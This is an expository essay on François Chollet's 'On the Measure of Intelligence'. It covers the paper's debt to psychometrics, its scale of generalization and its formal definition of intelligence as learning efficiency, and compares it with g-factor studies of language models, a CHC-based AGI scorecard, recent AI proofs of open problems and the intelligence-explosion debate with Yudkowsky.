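# François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" and its psychometric account of generalization

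## What the paper borrows from the measurement of human intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence*, which François Chollet published in November 2019 while he was a researcher at Google, is about how to define and test intelligence in machines. Chollet starts from the problem that researchers have no common measure for ranking a program that plays chess, another that sorts photographs, and a person who does both and much more. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its existing knowledge and new experience into skill at new tasks. The paper includes a formula for this efficiency and a set of puzzles for testing it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). People now regularly cite scores on ARC and its successors when they argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine with the breadth of the human mind.

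Much of the paper's groundwork comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities with tests and statistics. Chollet complains that AI researchers have mostly ignored the field. He adopts its central distinction and its standards for a good test, but rejects much of the rest.

### A century of mental tests

The French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built the first intelligence test in 1905 to distinguish children with mental disabilities from those who merely behaved badly. A year earlier, the British psychologist Charles Spearman had noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. For example, people with good vocabularies also tend to have good memories and do well on spatial puzzles. The average correlation between two such tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where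 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, according to figures collected in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023).

Spearman proposed that a single factor of general intelligence explained why people's scores on different tests correlate. Psychologists extract this factor with factor analysis, a technique for finding a few hidden variables that could account for a large table of correlations. The biggest one, the g factor, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's scores.

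Later work described the levels below g. Raymond Cattell separated fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about new problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has already acquired. In a typical fluid test, the test-taker works out which figure is missing from a grid of abstract figures. A typical crystallized test is a vocabulary quiz. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, now the dominant account, arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top. The middle layer holds broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, visual processing, short-term memory, reading and writing, and processing speed. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of sixteen. The bottom layer holds more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction and spatial scanning.

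Every entry in that hierarchy is an ability, and for Chollet this is the main lesson. A skill is how well a system performs one task, which anyone can observe. A chess rating, for example, measures skill. An ability is an inferred capacity that supports skill at many tasks, including new ones. Psychologists infer fluid reasoning from how scores correlate across a battery of tests, and they assume that people have not practised for the tests.

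### Degrees of generalization

Chollet replaces a hierarchy of abilities with a scale of generalization, which he defines as the capacity to handle situations or tasks that differ from those encountered before. The lowest level of the scale is no generalization. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by running through every possible game is at this level because no position can be new to it.

Local generalization, or robustness, is the ability to handle new examples of a familiar kind after seeing many others. An image classifier trained on many labelled pictures of cats and dogs has this ability if it can sort new pictures of cats and dogs. Chollet thinks machine learning had focused on this kind of generalization from the 1950s up to the time he was writing.

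Broad generalization, or flexibility, is the ability to handle a category of related tasks, including unexpected situations. Chollet's example is a robot that can enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. A fully self-driving car would also count. In 2019 he doubted that even the most advanced AI systems had this ability.

Extreme generalization is the open-ended ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything earlier. Chollet could name only biological examples, humans and possibly some other species. He reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalization over the tasks within human experience, because he does not believe human intelligence is general in any absolute sense.

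Chollet then compares this scale with CHC. Extreme generalization corresponds to the g factor, broad generalization within some domain to a broad ability, and the two lowest degrees to skill at particular tasks.

A situation can be new to a system but familiar to the people who built it. Suppose an engineer studies a thousand puzzles of one type, works out the trick, and writes a program that applies it. Each puzzle is new to the program, which has never processed one before. Chollet calls this kind of success system-centric generalization, and it is the only kind measured in standard machine-learning theory. Developer-aware generalization is stricter because the situation must be new to both the system and its developers. In effect, the developer becomes part of the system under test, so whatever the developer knew in advance no longer counts as the machine's achievement. Chollet argues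 that humans also pass this stricter test, with evolution as the developer, because people today cope with situations that none of their ancestors faced.

### What Chollet keeps and what he drops

Chollet does not simply give machines an IQ test because he wants to measure developer-aware generalization. Researchers suggested using such tests in 1964, and around the same time a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind they contain. But a developer can read the test, solve the abstract form of the problem, and write the solution into the code, in which case the score reflects the developer's ability rather than the program's. Examiners can reasonably assume that a child has not spent a year rehearsing, but they cannot hold a software company to the same assumption. Chollet makes the same complaint about the multi-task benchmarks that were popular in 2019, such as the GLUE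 collection of language tasks. These benchmarks include more tasks, but developers still know what the tasks are.

So he keeps the method and discards the existing tests. A proper test of machine intelligence should use a battery of tasks, and those tasks should be unknown both to the system and to its developers. He also takes over four quality standards:

- reliability: the same system gets the same result at another time or in another laboratory;
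- validity: the test's makers can state what it assumes, which abilities it measures and how well it predicts them;
- standardization: researchers share the same benchmark;
- freedom from bias: a test for both humans and machines should not depend on knowledge that only humans acquire, or on fast reactions, where machines have an unfair edge.

Chollet does not adopt the detailed taxonomy. Psychologists still disagree about how many abilities there are and how to group them (a rival theory, g-VPR, has four layers where CHC has three), and a taxonomy of human abilities may be too specific to humans to serve as a blueprint for machines. He treats it as a source of inspiration at most.

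He also leaves out crystallized abilities such as reading and writing. They come from experience, which makes them hard to tell apart from skills, and he reasons that a system able to learn efficiently in some domain will have no trouble developing that domain's crystallized abilities. That seems right, but a test built this way gives little idea of what a system can do today, which is what most people who use one want to know.

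### How good is the match?

Chollet writes that his scale of generalization "seems to mirror" the organization of human abilities, and he is right to hedge because the match is an analogy. The g factor is a statistic about differences between people, while generalization is a property of a single system facing something new and could be measured even if only one system existed. Either can exist without the other. A thousand identical geniuses who could learn anything would all get the same scores, so there would be no variation to analyse and no g factor. If three lookup tables stored the answers to 20%, 50% and 80% of the questions on each of a dozen tests, their scores would correlate perfectly and one factor would account for all of the variation, yet every table would get zero on a thirteenth test.

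Psychologists disagree about whether g is a real mental capacity. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes the regularity. Hardly anyone disputes the regularity, but its cause is contested. The correlations between test scores would also appear if each test drew on an overlapping sample of many small mental processes, or if different abilities helped each other grow during childhood. Chollet's comparison of g to physical fitness is closer to these explanations. Sprint times, swimming times and basketball throws would all correlate across people, and a statistical analysis would produce a "physical g", even though fitness comes from many interdependent factors. If g is a summary of that kind, it is an odd match for extreme generalization, which he treats as a capacity with real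 effects.

The lower layers also match only loosely. Chollet puts skills and test tasks at the bottom of the hierarchy, but CHC's bottom layer consists of narrow abilities. A narrow ability such as induction is an inferred capacity that supports many tasks, so by Chollet's own definitions it is not a skill. In the middle layer, CHC sorts abilities by type of mental process, whereas his examples of broad generalization are areas of activity. Driving through an unfamiliar city takes vision, memory and quick decisions, so a flexible self-driving car would not correspond to any one CHC ability. Chollet also built ARC to measure fluid intelligence, which CHC places in the middle layer, while he identifies general intelligence with the top layer. This last mismatch may be small, since some psychologists hold that fluid reasoning and g are practically the same.

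The distinction between skill and ability still holds, because it never depended on the mapping. But the hundred years of evidence for the g factor is about people's test scores, so Chollet's scale of generalization needs separate support.

### A g factor among language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, exist in thousands of versions, so researchers can treat them as a population and look for g. Ilić and Gignac did this with scores from Hugging Face, a public repository of models. They downloaded results for 3,862 models in March 2024, removed near-duplicates, which left 591, and chose twelve tests to represent four of CHC's broad abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. All twelve tests correlated positively with one another, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, both well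 above the human figures.

Ilić and Gignac did not find the four broad abilities. The factor structure they had specified in advance gave negative variances, which are impossible, so they settled on a general factor plus a weaker one that combined reading with specialist knowledge. Fluid reasoning did not form a separate factor, but the tests were poorly suited to detecting one. In HellaSwag, one of the three "fluid" tests, the model picks the most likely continuation of a short everyday scene. Its scores correlated 0.95 with a reading test and only 0.45 with another "fluid" test, a set of elementary mathematics questions. Ilić and Gignac concede that none of their tests was a good measure of fluid reasoning. They named their general factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement.

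Model size is one other possible explanation for such a strong common factor. The general factor correlated 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concludes from similar leaderboard data that the dominant factor looks like a proxy for scale. Kearns also doubts that language models form a population in the statistical sense, since companies may release only the models that do well in internal testing, and the field changes so fast that stable factors are hard to find.

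Time may also explain the pattern, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer found that a first component (a close relative of a general factor) accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. It still accounted for 77% after he subtracted the steady improvement over time, so release dates explain only part of the pattern. He also reports that the general factor weakened once models trained for step-by-step reasoning arrived in late 2024, from 92% (eight models) to 64% (four models) on four benchmarks. He calls such results provisional.

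Similarity between the benchmarks may explain much of what remains. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten popular benchmarks, in which a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation. The paper interprets this partly as a defect of the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing.

A common factor implies that a model doing well on one of these tests will probably do well on the others, and that an average over them is meaningful. But a common factor cannot show that any model can handle tasks that neither it nor its developers have seen. The lookup tables would produce the same statistics, and the tests in these studies are mostly public benchmarks that every developer knows.

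### The taxonomy as a template

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do almost exactly what Chollet advised against. They define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and how good it is at each, and they use CHC as the template for testing this. They argue that because humans are the only known example of general intelligence, a test should follow the best-supported map of human abilities. Kevin McGrew, the psychologist who combined Carroll's three layers with the Cattell-Horn theory, co-wrote the paper.

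They exclude physical abilities such as touch and motor skill, leaving ten domains worth ten points each. For each domain, they describe tasks and give examples, often adapted from human test batteries. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time rather than a fixed set of questions. They graded two OpenAI models as follows.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
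|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These grades date from October 2025. In August 2026 the project site of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the same two models, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares that model's results with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence, and notes that the model has not been directly evaluated on some of the proposed dimensions. So 57% is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

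Chollet would exclude the first three rows, which measure acquired, or crystallized, knowledge. Those rows supply 18 of GPT-4's 27 points and 29 of GPT-5's 57. Without them, GPT-4 scores 9 out of 70 (13%) and GPT-5 scores 28 out of 70 (40%). Hendrycks and colleagues place ARC under on-the-spot reasoning, which is one of ten domains, so a system that could not solve any novel problems could still score 90% on their scale.

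Hendrycks and colleagues openly describe their weights as one reasonable choice among many. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* gives a CHC list in which long-term storage and retrieval form a single ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues' separate domains for storage and retrieval are merged and the resulting nine domains are weighted equally, GPT-5's score rises from 57% to 61% with no change in its answers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) sensibly separates CHC, which has an independent origin in human data, from the weights and the adaptation of its tests to machines, which are discretionary choices that anyone using the score should disclose. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes a sharper objection to the total, that an average lets brilliance in one domain hide a complete absence of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues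 acknowledge that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

They deal less well with tasks known in advance. They warn that companies train on material close to the tests, and advise examiners to rephrase questions or use similar but different ones. This catches a model that has memorized particular items, but does little about a developer who reads the published list of task types and prepares for each one. Developer-aware generalization is meant to rule out that kind of preparation.

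The two approaches come closest on memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues define that domain as the ability to keep learning new information from recent experience, which is near the centre of what Chollet means by intelligence. The score is also a reason to be cautious about using any short test on a machine. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, so an examiner who has measured a few can make a fair guess at the rest. But GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics despite its zero for memory storage. The strong general factor that Ilić and Gignac found would not have revealed this gap, because none of their twelve tests measured memory.

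## Why skill does not prove intelligence, and why generality has limits

In people, high skill is usually a sign of broad ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and the abilities she used to learn it would also have helped her learn law or engineering. Chollet argues that the same inference fails for machines, which is much of why his distinction between skill and ability matters. He also argues that no mind, including the human mind, is general in an absolute sense.

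### The argument against measuring skill

In 1968 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined the field as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. On that definition, a good result at a hard human task is success. Chollet's case against it goes like this:

1. People start with little built-in knowledge of any particular task and get limited practice at it. To become skilled they need a general ability to learn, so their skill is evidence of intelligence.
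2. A machine can reach the same skill because its developers built in unlimited knowledge of the task, or because they supplied unlimited training data.
3. Neither built-in knowledge nor extra data has to make the machine any better at generalizing.
4. So skill at a task that the developers knew in advance is not evidence that the machine is intelligent.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is Chollet's example of built-in knowledge. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell wrote that chess involves planning, evaluation, search and several kinds of learning, and researchers hoped that a machine would need all of these to master the game. Newell was right about how people play, but Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without any of the learning. It searched and evaluated possible moves and replies on a scale no person could match. It could do nothing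 except play chess, and its builders had learned little about human thought.

Chollet uses a thought experiment about training data. A program stores a table of game situations, each with a good move attached. In a new situation, it finds the most similar entry and copies that move. The program learns, and even generalizes weakly, since it can respond to situations it has never stored. But its ability to generalize depends entirely on its rule for judging similarity, which stays the same as the table grows, so more entries make it a better player without making it better at generalizing. Chollet says a program like this could "solve" any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data.

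The table proves that skill can rise while generalization stays flat. It doesn't prove that any real system works this way, and a complicated task would need too large a table. If a situation has ten features with ten possible values each, a complete table has ten billion entries. With thirty features it has 10^30, more than any computer could store. A system that plays well after seeing a tiny fraction of the possible situations must therefore be generalizing. So the conclusion is too strong. Skill is no evidence of generalization when knowledge and data are unlimited, but skill reached from a known, modest amount of both is some evidence. Chollet could accept this amendment, since he wants evaluators to control for both knowledge and data.

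Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the team battle game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play, more than 13,000 times as much as a person would get by playing eight hours a day for ten years. It beat top human players, but only in a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found strategies within days that reliably beat it. A person can also lose to a new strategy, but would start adjusting after a few defeats.

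Five's losses are weaker evidence about its general intelligence than how much it practiced and the restricted cast of characters it played with. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even a very capable machine will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious to us, so such failures do not by themselves show a lack of general intelligence, just as a high IQ score would not show its presence.

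### Is this just moving the goalposts?

Chollet distinguishes the process of intelligence from its product. Deep Blue's engineers used their intelligence to write a chess program, but the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper that record a proof. We rarely need to separate the two in humans, because both are in the same head. Chollet uses this distinction to answer the objection that his argument is another case of what the writer Pamela McCorduck called the "AI effect". She observed that whenever a program did something new, such as playing good checkers, critics said that it was not thinking.

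This argument works for Deep Blue, but someone could repeat it against any machine forever. Chollet avoids this problem because he said in 2019 that learning new skills across a broad range of tasks, unknown beforehand to both the system and its developers, would count. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) is impatient with sceptics who don't commit themselves in this way. He complains of a "neverending shell game" in which they promise to reconsider after the next achievement and then find a reason why it doesn't count. He says that even his most sceptical colleagues of twenty years ago would have treated an AI solution to one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Problems as a warning sign.

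Chollet calls task performance a perfectly appropriate measure when the task, as first specified, is all that anyone wants from the system. A hospital that wants a program to read scans accurately, for example, need not care how the program acquired that skill. The same reasoning extends to the danger of a known skill, since a program that breaks into banks is dangerous whether its developers hard-coded the method or it found one itself. Chollet objects when people use the score to predict what a system will do in situations nobody planned for, as with a household robot or a self-driving car. That prediction matters for danger too, because a safeguard the system has never met holds only if the system can't find a way around it.

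### Open problems that AI has solved

In 2019 Chollet put the deep learning models of the time in the same class as lookup tables. He thought they could reach any level of skill, but only with examples that densely covered every situation they would face. He cited work in which 30 million training situations were not enough to teach a model to drive. He allowed that later methods might generalize more strongly, but said that winning at video games with unlimited data would not prove that they did.

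Unsolved research problems are a much fairer test, because developers cannot build in the answers or include them in the training data. In September 2025 Aaronson wrote that AI could help a researcher get unstuck but almost certainly could not write a whole paper correctly and well (quoted in Willison, 2025), a judgment that did not hold for long.

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. An algorithm that uses random choices, published in 1995, finds the tree in linear time, meaning that the number of steps is proportional to the number of links. Without random choices, the best proven running time, from 2000, was longer by a factor that grows so slowly that it is below five for any network anyone could build. An online list of open problems, *Minimum Spanning Tree*, still listed the question of whether that factor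 could be removed as unsolved in August 2026. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed it in November 2026 with *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. In a passage quoted in Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified and simplified the work. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had once spent about two years on the same problem.

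A second result shows more clearly how new the ideas were. Mathematicians have long wanted to know how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years they knew only that the answer lay between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four with a network of 1,581 points. OpenAI ruled out five in 2026 by proving that any five-colouring of the plane would give rise to one with a certain regularity, called weak measurability, and that no such colouring exists. The computer scientist Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had first assumed that OpenAI had instead cleverly searched for a larger network. Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings before, but using them to settle the question for all colourings was new.

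Neither built-in answers nor a lookup table can explain these results, because nobody had the answers, and the closest published success on the plane, de Grey's network, suggested a different method. The results fall short of extreme generalization, which also requires the kind of task to be new, because the training data contained decades of related work and OpenAI knew that people would give its models mathematics problems. But they go far beyond local generalization, and probably beyond anything Chollet believed a machine could do in 2019. His premise that training can raise skill without improving generalization remains true of the lookup table and perhaps of OpenAI Five, but it does not describe what training does to language models.

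The proofs are much weaker evidence of efficiency, which is what Chollet's definition measures. Astra trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and any comparison with a human mathematician depends on whether that text counts as prior knowledge or as experience. Computing costs can also be large. Aaronson estimates that OpenAI spent about $15 million or more to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, for the case with an external force. The solution built on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered.

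Failed attempts are harder to count. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being surprised that a large batch of results OpenAI released in October didn't include a conjecture of his, because he assumed the company had tried it. The startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof a few weeks later, using its own research software with an internal Anthropic model, and Aaronson doesn't know how much the software contributed. A list of successes can show that a system generalizes, but measuring how efficiently it does so would also require knowing its failures, the resources it used and how much outside help it had. The human attempts also took a lot of work, since many specialists had spent decades on these problems.

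### Can any intelligence be fully general?

These are all problems that people pose and care about. Chollet thinks "general intelligence" only makes sense relative to a range of tasks like this, which he calls a scope.

Chollet begins with the No Free Lunch theorem. If every possible problem counts equally, any two problem-solving algorithms do equally well on average. For example, two of the 16 possible sequences of four coin flips start with three heads, and one ends in heads while the other ends in tails. If both are equally likely, no rule for guessing the fourth flip can be right more than half the time. The same is true after any other three flips. A rule can beat chance only if some sequences are more common than others and the rule favours the common ones.

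Chollet correctly concludes from the no-free-lunch theorem that every learner needs assumptions about the problems it will meet. But this puts no particular limit on human or machine intelligence, because the problems that come up in our universe are not an even sample of all possible problems. Chollet acknowledges this in the 2019 paper. He had relied on the theorem more heavily in a 2017 essay, and Aaronson responded that it was trivial and not useful for understanding the limits of AI.

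So the case has to rest on what people are actually like, and Chollet uses his analogy with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna, yet they can climb Everest and swim across lakes. They would still fail in almost all of the universe by volume, including on Venus and in interstellar space. He thinks the mind can similarly do much more than evolution required, but only a tiny part of everything conceivable.

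Chollet's best evidence that generality has limits comes from route-finding. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map. When researchers ask for the longest route instead, people do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest point not yet visited. The two tasks would be equally easy for a program that checked every route. People seem to find short routes with perceptual tricks that evolved for navigation, and these tricks don't help with long ones. Chollet also notes that we can fit shapes together in two dimensions, but struggle in three and can't do it in four.

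These limits apply to unaided people. Anyone who has heard of the farthest-point rule can apply it with a pencil, and a programmer can do better still. Chollet concedes in a footnote that groups and tools make people more general, but he calls the gain incremental. That seems to understate it, since one of those tools is mathematics, which lets people work in four dimensions without much trouble.

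### A universal scale

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted the kind of absolute measure that Chollet rejects. In 2007 they boiled down some 70 definitions of intelligence to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version, universal intelligence, is a weighted sum over every environment that a computer program can describe:

intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits counts for about a thousandth as much. Because the weights are unequal, the No Free Lunch theorem does not apply.

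Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in effect defends this approach in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He compares ways of predicting a coin. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias instead. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so 150 heads and 75 tails give about 67%. Within a couple of hundred flips, it does about as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, and it also works for coins with any other bias. A person can also notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-in-three chance of heads. The most general method is Solomonoff induction, an idealized procedure that no real computer can carry out, which learns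 any pattern that a short program could produce. Each learner succeeds in more kinds of world than the last, and none has to do much worse than guessing if the world is patternless. So one can rank learners by generality without consulting human tastes, provided the world has some compact order, as ours does.

Chollet replies that any measurement needs a scope, and that the value of a scope is subjective. He argues that we would have no interest in a system whose abilities did not overlap with ours, and might not even recognize it as intelligent. He mentions that people have often failed to notice intelligence in octopuses, but this weakens his argument, because it is a reason to want a measure that doesn't depend on human judgment. The practical objections to universal intelligence are stronger. No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program in general, and the weights depend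 on which programming language is used, so the measure still involves a choice of scope.

Chollet therefore has the better proposal for a test that someone could run this year. Yudkowsky is right that generality comes in degrees that need not depend on humans, and Chollet's view of general intelligence as a spectrum is compatible with this.

### Limited scope and superhuman AI

Machines with a limited scope could still outperform people. Chollet sees no prior reason to treat human efficiency as an upper bound, and he accepts that machines might generalize better than people within the human range of tasks, or cover a wider range. Aaronson made a similar point on the podcast AXRP (2023), where he attributed the brain's limits to mundane things such as its energy supply and the width of the birth canal.

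Chollet has been much more doubtful about an intelligence explosion. In AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he describes the idea as an AI that works on building AI, improves its own algorithm, and repeats the process with exponentially growing intelligence. In his 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which Yudkowsky quotes at length, Chollet first argues that intelligence is specialized, an octopus's for being an octopus and a human's for being human. He concludes that intelligence is tied to a particular body, upbringing and culture, so nobody can increase it indefinitely by tuning the brain alone. He adds that people with extraordinary IQs do not gain extraordinary power, and that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks that keep progress roughly linear.

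Yudkowsky's best counterexample is AlphaGo Zero. It played only Go, yet in three days of playing against itself it surpassed everything human players had worked out about the game. He agrees that a learner always needs some experience to master a specific problem, but that could mean three days or three decades. As for IQ, human brains are all close to the same design, so we can learn little from the differences between people about a mind that is far larger or faster. Likewise, the failure of even the smartest chimpanzees to build a rocket was no guide to what humans could do.

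Yudkowsky clearly has the better argument on scope. An intelligence explosion requires a machine that is very good at AI research, not one that can solve every conceivable problem. People already do AI research, so it lies within the human scope. Chollet also concedes that a machine might learn more efficiently than people over that same scope, so limits on generality do not make an explosion impossible.

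The argument from bottlenecks is separate and stronger. Even Yudkowsky allows that AI researchers who think a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fiftyfold, because some of the work would not keep pace. He also broadly agreed in 2017 that recent scientific progress had been linear, though he blamed human institutions. Chollet gave mathematics as one example, saying it was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920. That example no longer holds. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released 372 results on one day in October 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how hard it is even to approximate the best solution to many optimization problems. But proofs need no laboratory, so slow experiments would hold AI back least in mathematics. They hold it back more in AI research, where a model can try out small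 ideas in code within minutes, but testing a new design at full size still takes chips, electricity and a long training run.

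## The formal definition of intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet turns his definition into a formula that weighs a learner's new skills against what it knew beforehand (its priors) and the relevant information it received while learning (its experience). The learner earns more credit for tasks that require more generalization. Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, but it still shows what the definition rewards.

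### Training and testing

Chollet describes learning as an exchange between a task and an intelligent system. The task produces situations, such as chess positions, and scores the responses to them. The system writes a "skill program", which does the actual responding. Each step of training goes like this:

1. The task produces a situation.
2. The system writes a skill program without seeing that situation.
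3. The skill program responds, and the task returns a score and some feedback, which may be partial or late.
4. The system updates itself using the situation, the response and the feedback.

When training ends, the system writes a final skill program, and the evaluator tests only that program on new situations. The program may carry information from one situation to the next, but the system can no longer rewrite it. The program's skill is its average total score over all possible runs of the test. The evaluator chooses the skill threshold at which the task counts as solved.

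If a developer trains a neural network to play a game, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. The network has skill, but only the procedure that produced it has intelligence. A language model that works out a new puzzle from examples in its prompt is harder to classify, because it learns something while its weights stay frozen. The natural reading is that the model is the intelligent system and the method it finds for the puzzle is the skill program.

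### Counting information in programs

Algorithmic complexity, written H(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string s. A million ones in a row have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A million random coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the list can print them. The relative form, H(s|t), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when given t as input. If t is a long random string and s is the same string backwards, H(s) is large but H(s|t) is tiny.

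Programs are strings too, so Chollet can use H to ask how much of a solution the learner already had. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the test, and let T be the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. M₀ is the learner before training, Mₜ is the learner at step t, and dₜ is the data it receives at that step. Then:

priors = [H(S) − H(S|M₀)] / H(S)

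experience = Σ [H(S|Mₜ) − H(S|Mₜ, dₜ)] / H(S)

generalization difficulty = H(S|T, M₀) / H(S)

Priors are the fraction of the solution that the learner's initial state supplies. Irrelevant knowledge adds almost nothing, so having an encyclopedia in memory would barely lower the intelligence score of a robot learning to juggle. Experience is the sum, over all steps, of the relevant information presented that is new to the learner. If a slow learner misses a fact the first time, the fact is counted again when it reappears, so experience can exceed 1.

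Difficulty is the fraction of the solution left unexplained by the untrained learner and T together. It is developer-aware because it leaves out anything the developers built in. Chollet calls difficulty the fraction of the solution "explained by" the training solution, but his formula gives the unexplained fraction. He must mean the unexplained fraction, because he says that a task has zero difficulty if the training solution already works in the test.

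The whole measure is an average over the tasks in the scope, where each task contributes:

value × skill × expected [generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task. The expectation is over the courses of training the learner might go through. A course that leaves the learner below the threshold adds nothing, so a learner that succeeds half the time gets half the credit.

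### When the simplest rule fails

Chollet illustrates difficulty with three labelled points on a line. A learner trains on two of them, −0.75 (False) and 0.15 (True), and is tested on the third, −0.1 (True). One of the shortest programs that fits the training points answers True whenever x is greater than 0, and it gets the test point wrong. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, since −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that the past alone would not justify. He gives the analogy of a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest way to get sweets and is badly prepared for everything else.

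Chollet's example depends on where he put the third point. If the label at −0.1 had been False, the short program would have been right and the longer one wrong. The simplest rule often does hold. Suppose a learner works out the law of gravity from a few observations of the planets, and the law is the shortest program that fits them. The law then predicts every later observation, so the task has zero generalization difficulty and the discovery adds nothing to the learner's score. The same is true of any puzzle whose answer follows the simplest rule that fits the examples. Chollet admits that his definition may seem counter-intuitive, but this is a more serious problem, because finding the simplest rule is often the hardest part of science.

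### A worked example

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, value and skill are both 1, and only one course of training is possible. The numbers below are invented, since nobody could measure them for a real learner.

| Learner | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Slower learner | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Well-prepared system | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
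| System that starts with the solution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learner A starts with 100 bits of relevant information and receives 500 more in training, and 400 bits of the solution are in neither its initial state nor the simplest training solution. Its score is 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. The slower learner reaches the same skill but needs to see much of the same information several times. The last system passes the test perfectly, but its intelligence score is zero because it had nothing to learn.

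A can pass after receiving only 600 of the 1,000 bits because any program that reaches the threshold will do, not just the shortest one. If A did write exactly the shortest program, without lucky guesses, all 1,000 bits would have to come from its priors and its training. The denominator would then be at least 1 (give or take a small constant), and A could score no more than 0.4.

### Problems with the formula

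Nobody can compute H in general, which is the most basic problem with Chollet's measure and one that Legg and Hutter's shares. A file compressor can put an upper limit on the length of a string's shortest description, but a shorter one may always exist. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), which also builds on algorithmic complexity, cites Gregory Chaitin's theorem that no formal system can prove that a string's complexity is above a certain limit. Chollet's measure consists of ratios and differences of such quantities, so if we use an upper limit for each one, we can't tell whether the result is too high or too low.

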